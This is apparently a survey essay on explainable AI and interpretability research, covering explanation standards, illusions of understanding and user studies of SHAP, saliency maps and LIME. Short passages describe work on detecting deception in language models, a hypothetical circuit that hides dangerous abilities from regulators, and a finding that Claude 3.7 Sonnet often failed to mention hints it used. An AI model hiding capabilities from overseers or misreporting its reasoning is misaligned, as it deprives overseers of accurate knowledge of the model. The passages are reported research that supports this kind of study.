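Two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs general standards. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is about the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes testable predictions. They compare valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

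| Source in the philosophy of science | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Bayesian accounts | Makes the observations probable, makes narrow predictions and connects separate observations |
| Thomas Kuhn | Is consistent and simple, and goes on to succeed with new data |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Could turn out false, and is hard to adjust when it does |
| Carl Hempel | Appeals to general laws |

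They define most of these mathematically. For two observations x₁ and x₂, the co-explanation of an explanation E is

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E)) ]

Suppose researchers disable a component and the network gets worse at both addition and subtraction. One explanation is that both tasks use a single circuit, which had an even chance of containing the component. Each result then had a probability of 0.5, and so did both together. Another explanation is that the tasks use separate circuits, each with an independent even chance of containing the component, so the two results together had a probability of only 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the first explanation scores log(0.5/0.25) = 1 because it connects the two results, while the second scores log(0.25/0.25) = 0.

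An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases log(accuracy) − complexity. With enough data, the lender's formula is hard to vary because removing the product term would make it much less accurate, and adding a term for the applicant's shoe size would make it more complex without making it more accurate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four methods for explaining networks. The simplest sorts inputs into clusters and gives no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers test how accurately and simply these features describe the activity, but some features hardly affect what the network does, so it is too easy to add more features.

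Circuits do well on accuracy and testability. Researchers also check whether a circuit is complete by removing the same parts from the circuit and the whole network, then comparing the results. Suppose the loan network has a backup copy of P and uses whichever of the two is larger. A circuit containing only P gives every applicant the right score, but it is incomplete because it omits the backup. If researchers disable P in both, the circuit gives the refused applicant 20, while the network still gives her 0.

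The fourth method, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof and the stronger the guarantee. For example, an auditor might want to check that the lender approves every debt-free applicant with an income of at least 10. She could run the model on every combination of income and missed payments. But if she knows that P multiplies missed payments by debt, she can instead prove the result in one line, because P is zero for all these applicants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this method takes account of the most virtues, though nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Jaburi has also published on compact proofs, so it would be useful to know whether other researchers would give the same grades.

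Ayonrinde and Jaburi found that current methods often neglect simplicity, connections between explanations, and general laws. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity, and they usually study circuits one at a time, even when two tasks share components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

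The criticism about connections is convincing, but the demand for laws is more doubtful. Machamer and colleagues observed that molecular biologists explain a great deal with very few universal laws. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to DNA. If neural networks resemble organisms, as Kästner and Crook believe, researchers may understand the networks well without finding many laws.

### What philosophy can add

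In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Researchers commonly assume that there is one, and when a larger sparse autoencoder splits a feature into several finer ones, they often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither kind of part is the only real one. They would choose a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead favour choosing the features with the shortest description, which they say makes the choice unique. Both could be right, since the shortest description may be unique and still be of little use to somebody looking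 for signs of deception.

Williams and colleagues also find the word "feature" ambiguous. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron, or something outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In the loan network, P is a vehicle. Finding P and finding out what it stands for require different evidence.

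The argument's best support comes from research on lying. In 2023, two teams showed that they could use a language model's internal activity to tell whether a statement was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the technique didn't generalize well, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Their objection led directly to a better experiment, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and intervened on the models to check that the information affected their outputs.

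Even with a perfect detector of deception, developers would still face the ethical question of which circuits to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one keeps celebrities' home addresses private, and one directs people who describe chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector might flag all three as deceptive, but developers should remove only the first.

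Williams and colleagues respond to the objection that interpretability researchers can do this philosophy themselves by arguing that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature. Some of their examples support a weaker conclusion. For instance, checking whether a network uses a piece of information is ordinary good practice in an experimental science, and researchers might have started doing it without philosophers, though later than they did.

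### Naming what a network has learned

Researchers usually name a feature based on the inputs that activate it most, often with help from a language model. To score the name, they can have another language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs, then calculate how well the predictions correlate with the actual responses.

The score depends heavily on which inputs are used to test the name. Suppose somebody names P "missed payments". Among applicants who all owe 10, P rises linearly with missed payments, so the correlation is 1. But for four applicants with debts of 10, 2, 0 and 20 who have missed 2, 5, 10 and 1 payments, P is 20, 10, 0 and 20, and the correlation is −0.99. Even a name that scores well on varied inputs describes only what the feature responds to. Researchers still need patching or a similar method to learn what the network does with the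 feature.

A feature like "debt times missed payments" is easy to name, but a large network may have learned categories that no human language has a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing new words for them to share. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words help people control the model, but people already had the ideas of length and variety, and it is harder to learn a concept that only the machine has.

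In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They gave four top grandmasters positions that were typical examples of these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions. The result suggests that people can learn at least some of the concepts in AlphaZero that are new to them.

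Four people are too few to show how often this would work, and these four were among the best chess players in the world. Their improvement at solving positions also doesn't show that they could have explained the concepts. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, they gained enabledness but perhaps not much comprehension. That may be enough to win games, but a loan officer who had learned a model's concepts only through practice couldn't explain a decision to the applicant.

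### Who ends up understanding

Mechanistic explanations are mostly for specialists. The refused applicant would get nothing from a diagram of P and its connections. Kästner and Crook reply that laypeople's trust in technology often depends on believing that someone understands it deeply. This is true of planes, and passengers benefit from engineers' knowledge without sharing it. But a specialist's understanding helps the applicant only if the specialist has studied the right model and somebody acts on the findings.

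AI systems increasingly do part of the investigating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that automate parts of the research. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that has a library of 32 basic analysis methods, traces unusual behaviour to internal mechanisms, and tests those mechanisms by intervention. Such automation could make it practical to study much larger models. But the researcher could end up like the loan officer who reads out answers from an explanation program, with nothing of her own to check them against. The researcher should at least be able to choose an intervention herself and predict the result before the system reports it.

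These projects don't depend on reverse-engineering an entire network. *Mechanist* aims more modestly to help researchers tell superficial errors from lasting risks, so that they can audit models earlier and more selectively. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) still describes the field as reverse-engineering how models process information, but considers its record in scientific discovery mixed. It mainly objects that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, and that researchers can't simply extract a well-organized explanation after training if nothing during training encouraged the model to form one.

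## The feeling of understanding and how to correct it

A researcher may feel that they understand a model's decision after tracing a circuit through the network, and an applicant may feel the same after reading a short refusal letter. People usually take this feeling as a sign that an explanation is good and that they can stop looking for another. Psychologists have found that the feeling is often misleading, and have tried several ways to correct it.

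### Why the feeling is poor evidence

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that feeling you understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a good explanation of it. The ancient physician Galen presumably felt he understood a patient's melancholy when he blamed it on black bile. Copernicus wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to putting the sun at the centre. He was much closer to the truth than Galen, but this reaction was not evidence that he was right.

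Trout traces the feeling partly to two biases. The first is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people judged which causes of death were most frequent and gave odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong in 10 to 15% of cases.

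The second is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Among those who tried to recall their estimates three to six months after the trip, 84% showed the bias, typically remembering their estimates as more accurate than they had been.

Hindsight is a particular problem for XAI because most explanations of AI decisions are given after the decision. A loan applicant who knows she was refused will find "debt and missed payments" an obvious reason, but she might have found "a short credit history" just as obvious. Trout makes a similar point about plane crashes. Investigators may learn from cockpit recordings that the crew was tired, the weather was bad and somebody misheard an instruction. These facts seem to explain the crash, but they are so common on safe flights that nobody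 could use them to predict the next crash.

People can also learn something without feeling that they understand it. In experiments that Trout cites, people heard several speakers say a series of words over several days. Afterwards they identified words faster and more accurately if the speaker was familiar, although they had not noticed learning anything about the voices. The Alien Zoo players who fed their packs well but couldn't say which plants mattered may also have learned without realizing it.

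Henk de Regt objected that Trout treats understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to the search for knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022) rejects this as a fundamental misinterpretation. Whichever reading is right, Trout's evidence concerns the feeling of understanding, while de Regt's account of intelligibility concerns an ability. An XAI researcher can therefore accept both, and test people's abilities without relying on how confident they feel.

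Trout's most practical worry is that people stop investigating once they feel they understand. The refused applicant stopped experimenting with the lender's form once she felt sure of her rule about missed payments, so she gave her brother bad advice.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists call people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes in detail:

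1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

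People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain. General overconfidence can't fully account for this, because ratings fell little or not at all when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. People usually notice immediately when they can't name a capital, but someone who can picture a zipper and name its parts may not notice that she doesn't know how the slider joins the teeth.

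People may also overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. Someone who can operate a device may therefore give herself a high rating when a researcher asks how well she understands how it works. Similarly, a loan officer who says she understands the lender's AI model may only mean that she knows how to enter an application and read the score.

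People also find it hard to separate their own knowledge from other people's. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes research by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher if they heard that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to obtain. If this applies to AI, a lender could make its customers feel better informed just by telling them that its engineers understand the model.

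Regression to the mean is a more sceptical explanation, but it alone shouldn't lower the average rating of a whole group. People whose first ratings are unusually high partly by chance will probably give lower ones next time, but those whose first ratings are unusually low will probably give higher ones.

The correction seems to spread beyond the thing people explain. In Wilson's first experiment, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices they had explained, and lowered them even more for similar devices they had not explained. In her second, part of the correction remained a week later. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that even explaining an unrelated phenomenon could expose the illusion of understanding. This would be useful if an officer who had struggled to explain one AI system became more careful about the next, though lower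 ratings are an improvement only for people who had overrated their understanding.

However, an explanation can be incomplete without creating an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026) writes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who keep trying to prove their explanations wrong stay aware of this. The applicant's rule about missed payments would have been good partial knowledge if she had added "at a debt of 10".

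### The illusion in a test of feature attribution

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) applied the procedure to XAI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss an instalment. The system was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The table showed SHAP values in colour, red where a feature raised the estimated risk and blue where it lowered it. Participants could also load other requests, or make up their own, and see what the system predicted.

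Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, once with 40 people recruited through a university mailing list and supervised by video call, and once with 107 graduates recruited online who worked alone. The table shows the average ratings on a 7-point scale, where 1 meant knowing which features the system used and 7 meant knowing exactly how much each value mattered and how the features interacted.

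| After participants had... | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seen predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| explored the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written an explanation of the system | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicted the system's output for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen how many predictions they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 25 of the 40 participants and 77 of the 107 rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. The online group's average rating was also lower than it had been before they saw any explanation, though they presumably knew more about the system by then.

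Their test results were poor. Out of eight questions, the supervised group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66. Both did significantly better than chance, but by less than one question. Six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three, so a person guessing at random would get 6/5 + 2/3, or just under 1.9, right on average.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings, as it had for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. The online group's ratings didn't change significantly until they saw their results. The supervised group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the online group, so explaining may expose the illusion only when people make a real effort. But the groups also differed in other ways, including how Chromik and colleagues recruited them. Designers who add a box labelled "explain this decision in your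 own words" shouldn't expect it to help much when users are in a hurry.

The study does not show whether SHAP values helped people understand the system. The online group's ratings rose by 0.42 points when they saw the values, but everyone who took the test had already seen them, so we can't tell whether people's accuracy also rose.

SHAP values easily produce the illusion because they hide interactions. An officer who sees the refused applicant's −10 for two missed payments, and similar values for other people who owe about 10, will probably feel that she knows how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. But the applicant's brother gets only −5 for five missed payments. If the officer tried to write down why five missed payments count against him less than two count against the applicant, she would realize that she didn't know.

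### Explanations without content and tools that experts misread

An explanation that conveys no information might still make people feel informed. Psychologists had already found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in an app that recommended food. People given empty explanations reported about as much trust in the app as people given real ones. Only 30 people took part, in three groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured trust, and people can trust a system without feeling that they understand it.

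A lender might give an empty explanation such as "we refused your application because our model rated it as unsuitable". Most people would notice that this is empty if they thought about it. "Our model considered your income, your debt and your payment record" is harder to recognize as empty because it is true and mentions all the right features. But the lender could send it to everyone, including the people it approves.

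Experts make related mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used tools such as SHAP to look for problems in data and models. According to Chromik and colleagues, the data scientists took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In another study cited by Chromik and colleagues, users did not question explanations of single predictions even when the researchers prompted them to.

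Neither study shows that laypeople would have done as well, so expertise may still help. But everyone else relies on experts like these to notice when an explanation is wrong. A company that gives its data scientists an explanation tool could test them as it would any other users, by planting a known fault in a model and seeing who finds it.

### Language models

A language model can produce an explanation of almost anything, in whatever style the reader likes. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to information from search engines and AI will strengthen people's illusions of understanding, especially if they overestimate a source's expertise or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The paper does not test this claim experimentally.

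Experiments published in 2025 suggest that explanations can make people trust a language model's answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

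Both experiments concern people's confidence in an answer. A person can be rightly confident that Austin is the capital of Texas without understanding how a model retrieved it. She might read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but it is an unreliable record of the computation. When Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. That figure may not hold for newer models.

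A model's account of its own reasoning can make people too sure that its answer is right and too sure that they know how the model reached it. Designers can partly address the first problem by having the model express doubt in cases where its answers are often wrong. This doesn't address the second problem, because a model can express the right amount of doubt about its answer and still describe steps it never took.

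### Explaining things to oneself

Asking people to explain can teach them something as well as show them what they don't know. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who went on to solve problems well had explained more of the steps to themselves and were better at noticing when they didn't understand one. Psychologists call the benefit of explaining things to oneself the self-explanation effect. But the students chose how much to explain, so the stronger ones may have explained more because they found it easier.

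Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) ruled this out by assigning people a task. People asked to explain why invented robots belonged to their categories were more likely to discover a subtle rule that covered every robot than people asked only to describe them. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) cites this research as evidence that people can learn more by producing an explanation than by receiving one.

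The same search for a general rule can mislead people, as it did the participants who became worse at classifying exceptions. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty see a particular danger for XAI because models often rely on accidental correlations in their data. People who explain such a model's outputs to themselves may invent a sensible reason for an accidental pattern.

The choice of cases should matter here, as it does in Bayesian teaching. If an officer had to explain the brother's approval as well as the applicant's refusal, she could not blame missed payments alone. She could still infer the wrong rule, such as that the lender refuses anyone who owes more than 5, so she would need further cases to test it.

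Mueller and colleagues want developers to design for this kind of active learning, and propose a "Self-Explanation Scorecard" for working out how a system can support it. They also recommend letting users experience a system's successes and failures, and having them criticize its decisions. They report research by Lamia Alam (2020) in which explanations of single decisions made people more satisfied immediately, while explanations of how the system worked affected their final judgments of how well they understood it. A designer who asks for ratings after each decision could therefore choose the wrong kind of explanation.

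### Making people think before they see the answer

People often accept an AI system's advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to reduce it with cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts quick judgments to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they tested three versions with 199 people who were making decisions about food. One version showed the AI's advice only if people asked for it. Another showed the advice after they had made a decision, which they could then change. The third made them wait for the advice.

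Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the feature that protected customers from bad advice. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more from cognitive forcing than people who don't.

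People can rely less on bad advice without understanding the system or the task. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied learning in three experiments on nutrition. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing that helped them later, even when they made their own choice first. People learned only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, so that they had to work out the answer themselves. They also made better decisions than people without help.

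For the loan officer, this suggests displaying "missed payments count for little here because this person owes only 2" and showing the decision only after she has predicted it. Writing down her prediction would also protect her from hindsight, since she couldn't later claim she had known all along that the brother would get the loan. Scientists similarly preregister studies by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which Heck recommends as a way to uncover illusions of understanding.

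Immediate feedback should help too. Trout mentions a 1987 study in which a rigorous schedule of feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he thinks it offers scientists little hope because they seldom find out so quickly whether they are right. The lender's model, however, can score any invented applicant immediately, so an officer could make 50 predictions in a morning and see how often she was right when she felt certain. This would calibrate her confidence about the model, but not about whether borrowers will repay, which she might not learn for years.

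### Learning theory as a basis for XAI

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty want to treat reading an AI explanation as a learning activity, an idea from earlier work by Anna Kawakami and colleagues. They would first ask what people need to learn and whether those people have the time and motivation to learn it, then design explanations that make people think further, and test those explanations against the agreed learning goals. They draw on eight families of learning theory, and the table applies five of them to the loan officer.

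| Theory | How people learn | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Rewards and punishments change what they do | Score her predictions of the model's decisions |
| Constructivist | They build knowledge from their own experience | Start from cases she has handled |
| Experiential | They practise where they will use the skill | Train her on the real application screen |
| Reflective | They connect new knowledge to what they already know | Ask her why a decision surprised her |
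| Social | They take part in a community | Have officers discuss difficult refusals together |

All of these sound sensible, but a designer could justify almost any of them by choosing the right theory. Only an experiment could show which would work best for this officer and this model. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty report no experiment in their position paper, and they acknowledge that the effect of an explanation is hard to isolate because so many things influence learning.

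The evidence for a learning approach comes from tests of single techniques. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, Gajos and Mamykina tested withholding the AI's recommendation, and Yang and colleagues tested Bayesian teaching. None tested the whole cycle of finding out what users need to learn, teaching it and checking that they have learned it.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty also suggest that people may sometimes learn enough without any explanation of the algorithm, for example by hearing about its limitations or experimenting with its inputs. This may be right for a user deciding when to rely on a system. An officer who knows that the lender's model is unreliable for debts above 30 can refer those cases to a colleague without knowing why the model fails.

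Learning takes effort, and they think designers should ask users for that effort only when the benefit is large. A loan officer who will use the model every week for years can reasonably spend a morning making predictions and finding out where she is wrong. The applicant wants only one loan, so it would be unkind to make her take a test before telling her how much debt to pay off.

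## Measuring whether explanations produce understanding

People can be sure they understand a system when they don't, and they can enjoy an explanation without learning much from it. To test whether an explanation works, researchers therefore have to give people a task that uses it and score their performance.

### Turning accounts of understanding into tests

Most accounts of understanding suggest a test. If understanding a system means having a good mental model of it, people who understand it should be able to predict its outputs. If Woodward is right about explanation, they should be able to work out how a change would affect the output. The table lists five tests, each with a question about the lender's formula, s = I − 2D − D·M, and its cut-off of 10.

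| Test | What someone who understands can do | A question about the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | Use a mental model to anticipate new cases | Would the lender approve someone with an income of 30, a debt of 5 and three missed payments? |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Answer "what if" questions | Would the refused applicant get the loan if her debt fell from 10 to 8? |
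| Spotting an error | Judge whether an output is reasonable | The lender approved a man with an income of 12, no debt and ten missed payments. Should it have? |
| Repairing the model | Trace a fault to its source and correct it | How could the lender change the formula to refuse him but still approve the applicant's brother? |
| Explaining in one's own words | Rephrase the reasons and apply them | Why do the brother's five missed payments count against him less than her two count against her? |

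Anyone with the formula and a calculator can work out that the answer to the first two questions is no. The third question also requires some knowledge of lending. One answer to the fourth is to subtract another point for each missed payment, but only someone who checked the brother's new score would know that this works.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) describes a common way to classify evaluations by how realistic they are. Some involve no people, as when a lender calculates how often a surrogate model agrees with its own model. Others give people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's decisions about invented applicants. The most realistic ones observe the intended users doing their real work. Calculations alone can't show that anyone has understood anything, and realistic studies are expensive, so most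 of the evidence comes from simplified tasks.

### One experiment step by step

Many of the most careful experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used models far smaller than current language models. Their results may not apply to current models, but their designs are still useful.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six methods of making saliency maps. One task used a classifier like the one mentioned earlier that told huskies from wolves by the background. A good explanation should help people discover this. The experiment had five steps:

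1. The researchers chose photographs so that the classifier was right about only half of them, which kept people from doing well just by giving their own answers.
2. They divided about 240 people into eight groups. Six groups got saliency maps, each made by a different method. A baseline group got no explanation. A control group got maps calculated from the photograph alone, in case seeing any map at all made people pay more attention.
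3. Everyone saw five photographs with the classifier's labels, along with the maps if their group had them.
4. The researchers took the maps away and asked people to predict the classifier's labels for seven new photographs. People could look back at the earlier examples, so they didn't have to rely on memory.
5. Everyone went through steps 3 and 4 twice more.

The researchers removed the maps in step 4 because explanations can reveal the answer. For example, the refused applicant's SHAP values are +40, −30 and −10, which add up to her score of 0. People shown the SHAP values for each new applicant could predict every decision by adding three numbers, without learning how the lender treats debt. *InterroLang* (2023) presents a system that explains language-processing models through dialogue. It includes a test with this problem, in which people saw explanations for the same inputs whose outputs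 they had to predict. Only six people took part, and four of them had co-written the paper.

Colin and colleagues score an explanation method by comparing people who saw its explanations with people who didn't:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for a new photograph x. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has seen K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has seen the same examples without them. The true label doesn't appear in the formula because the person is trying to predict the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong.

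After five examples, people who had seen maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 77.6% of the labels, compared with 55.7% for the baseline group, so the score is 77.6/55.7 = 1.39. The score was 1.29 after ten examples and 1.34 after fifteen. The combined score for all three rounds was 1.34.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. In the husky task, the baseline group averaged about 62%, so a perfect method would score about 1.6. With a baseline of 75%, it would score only 1.33.

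### Why the same maps helped on some tasks and not others

Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other tasks. In one, a classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the other, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A dagger in the table marks a score significantly better than the baseline of 1.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
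|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 † | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 † | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 † | 1.13 † | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 † | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 † | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped on two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. The researchers conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, since the control group scored only slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third.

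Researchers often evaluate saliency maps without testing them on people, by deleting the pixels a map rates as most important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence drops. A large drop suggests the map is faithful. In these experiments, maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people than other maps, and if anything slightly less useful. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion measure may itself be a poor one. Its result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. But a developer who relied on it to choose a method for users could easily have chosen one of the least helpful.

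Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what it detected there, the gap that Jacovi and colleagues identified in feature attribution. In support of this, they found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more similar in the two kinds of image. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks and the maps failed completely on just one, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

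### Predicting new cases and predicting changes

Hase and Bansal (2020) compared two kinds of prediction in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a forward test, people predict a model's output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see the model's output for one input and predict its output for an edited version. For a model that decides loan applications, a tester could ask a loan officer to predict the decision for a new applicant, or tell her that the model rejected an applicant and ask what it would decide if that applicant owed less.

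Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two neural networks on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five methods: LIME; a method that produces short rules; one that edits an input step by step until the prediction changes; one that shows a similar typical case; and a combination of all four.

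In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, people predicted the effect of each edit before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction.

Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted about 71% of the outputs for the income data, and LIME raised this by 11 percentage points. On counterfactual tests, accuracy started at about 63%, and the typical cases raised it by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant, including the one from combining four methods.

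These two successes could partly be luck. Hase and Bansal grouped the answers in two ways and tested 20 differences at the 5% level, so they could expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect. But most of their estimates were uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so some of the methods that appeared to fail may have helped. They also compared each person's score with that person's earlier score, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by putting different people in each group.

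One of the edited reviews shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for a counterfactual test. The network had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the rule-based explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced this word with "teary" and made some other changes. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't help people predict that the network would classify the edited version as negative. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people predicted this correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

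Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had made its prediction. They gave LIME and the combination the highest ratings, but higher ratings did not clearly predict correct answers to the matching counterfactual questions. For the movie reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may still be weakly related to accuracy, but they would have been a poor way to choose between these methods.

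### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

Colin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers made artificial images so that they would know exactly which features biased a model. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations made people better at identifying those features.

People can miss a mistake even when they can see exactly how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear formula. The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American ones. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments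 for which the two formulas almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. So seeing the formula helped people predict the model only if the formula was short. Even the short formula didn't make people follow good advice more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

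The third experiment measured this more directly with a "weight of advice":

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. People gave about the same weight to the open two-feature formula as to the hidden eight-feature one.

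The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure had the information they needed to notice the problem. But in the first two experiments, they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see inside the model.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. To test this, they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms to some versions of the fourth experiment. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the price less when there was no message, but with the message there was no significant difference. This fits their explanation, although pointing out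 the unusual rooms to everyone might have removed the difference whatever its cause.

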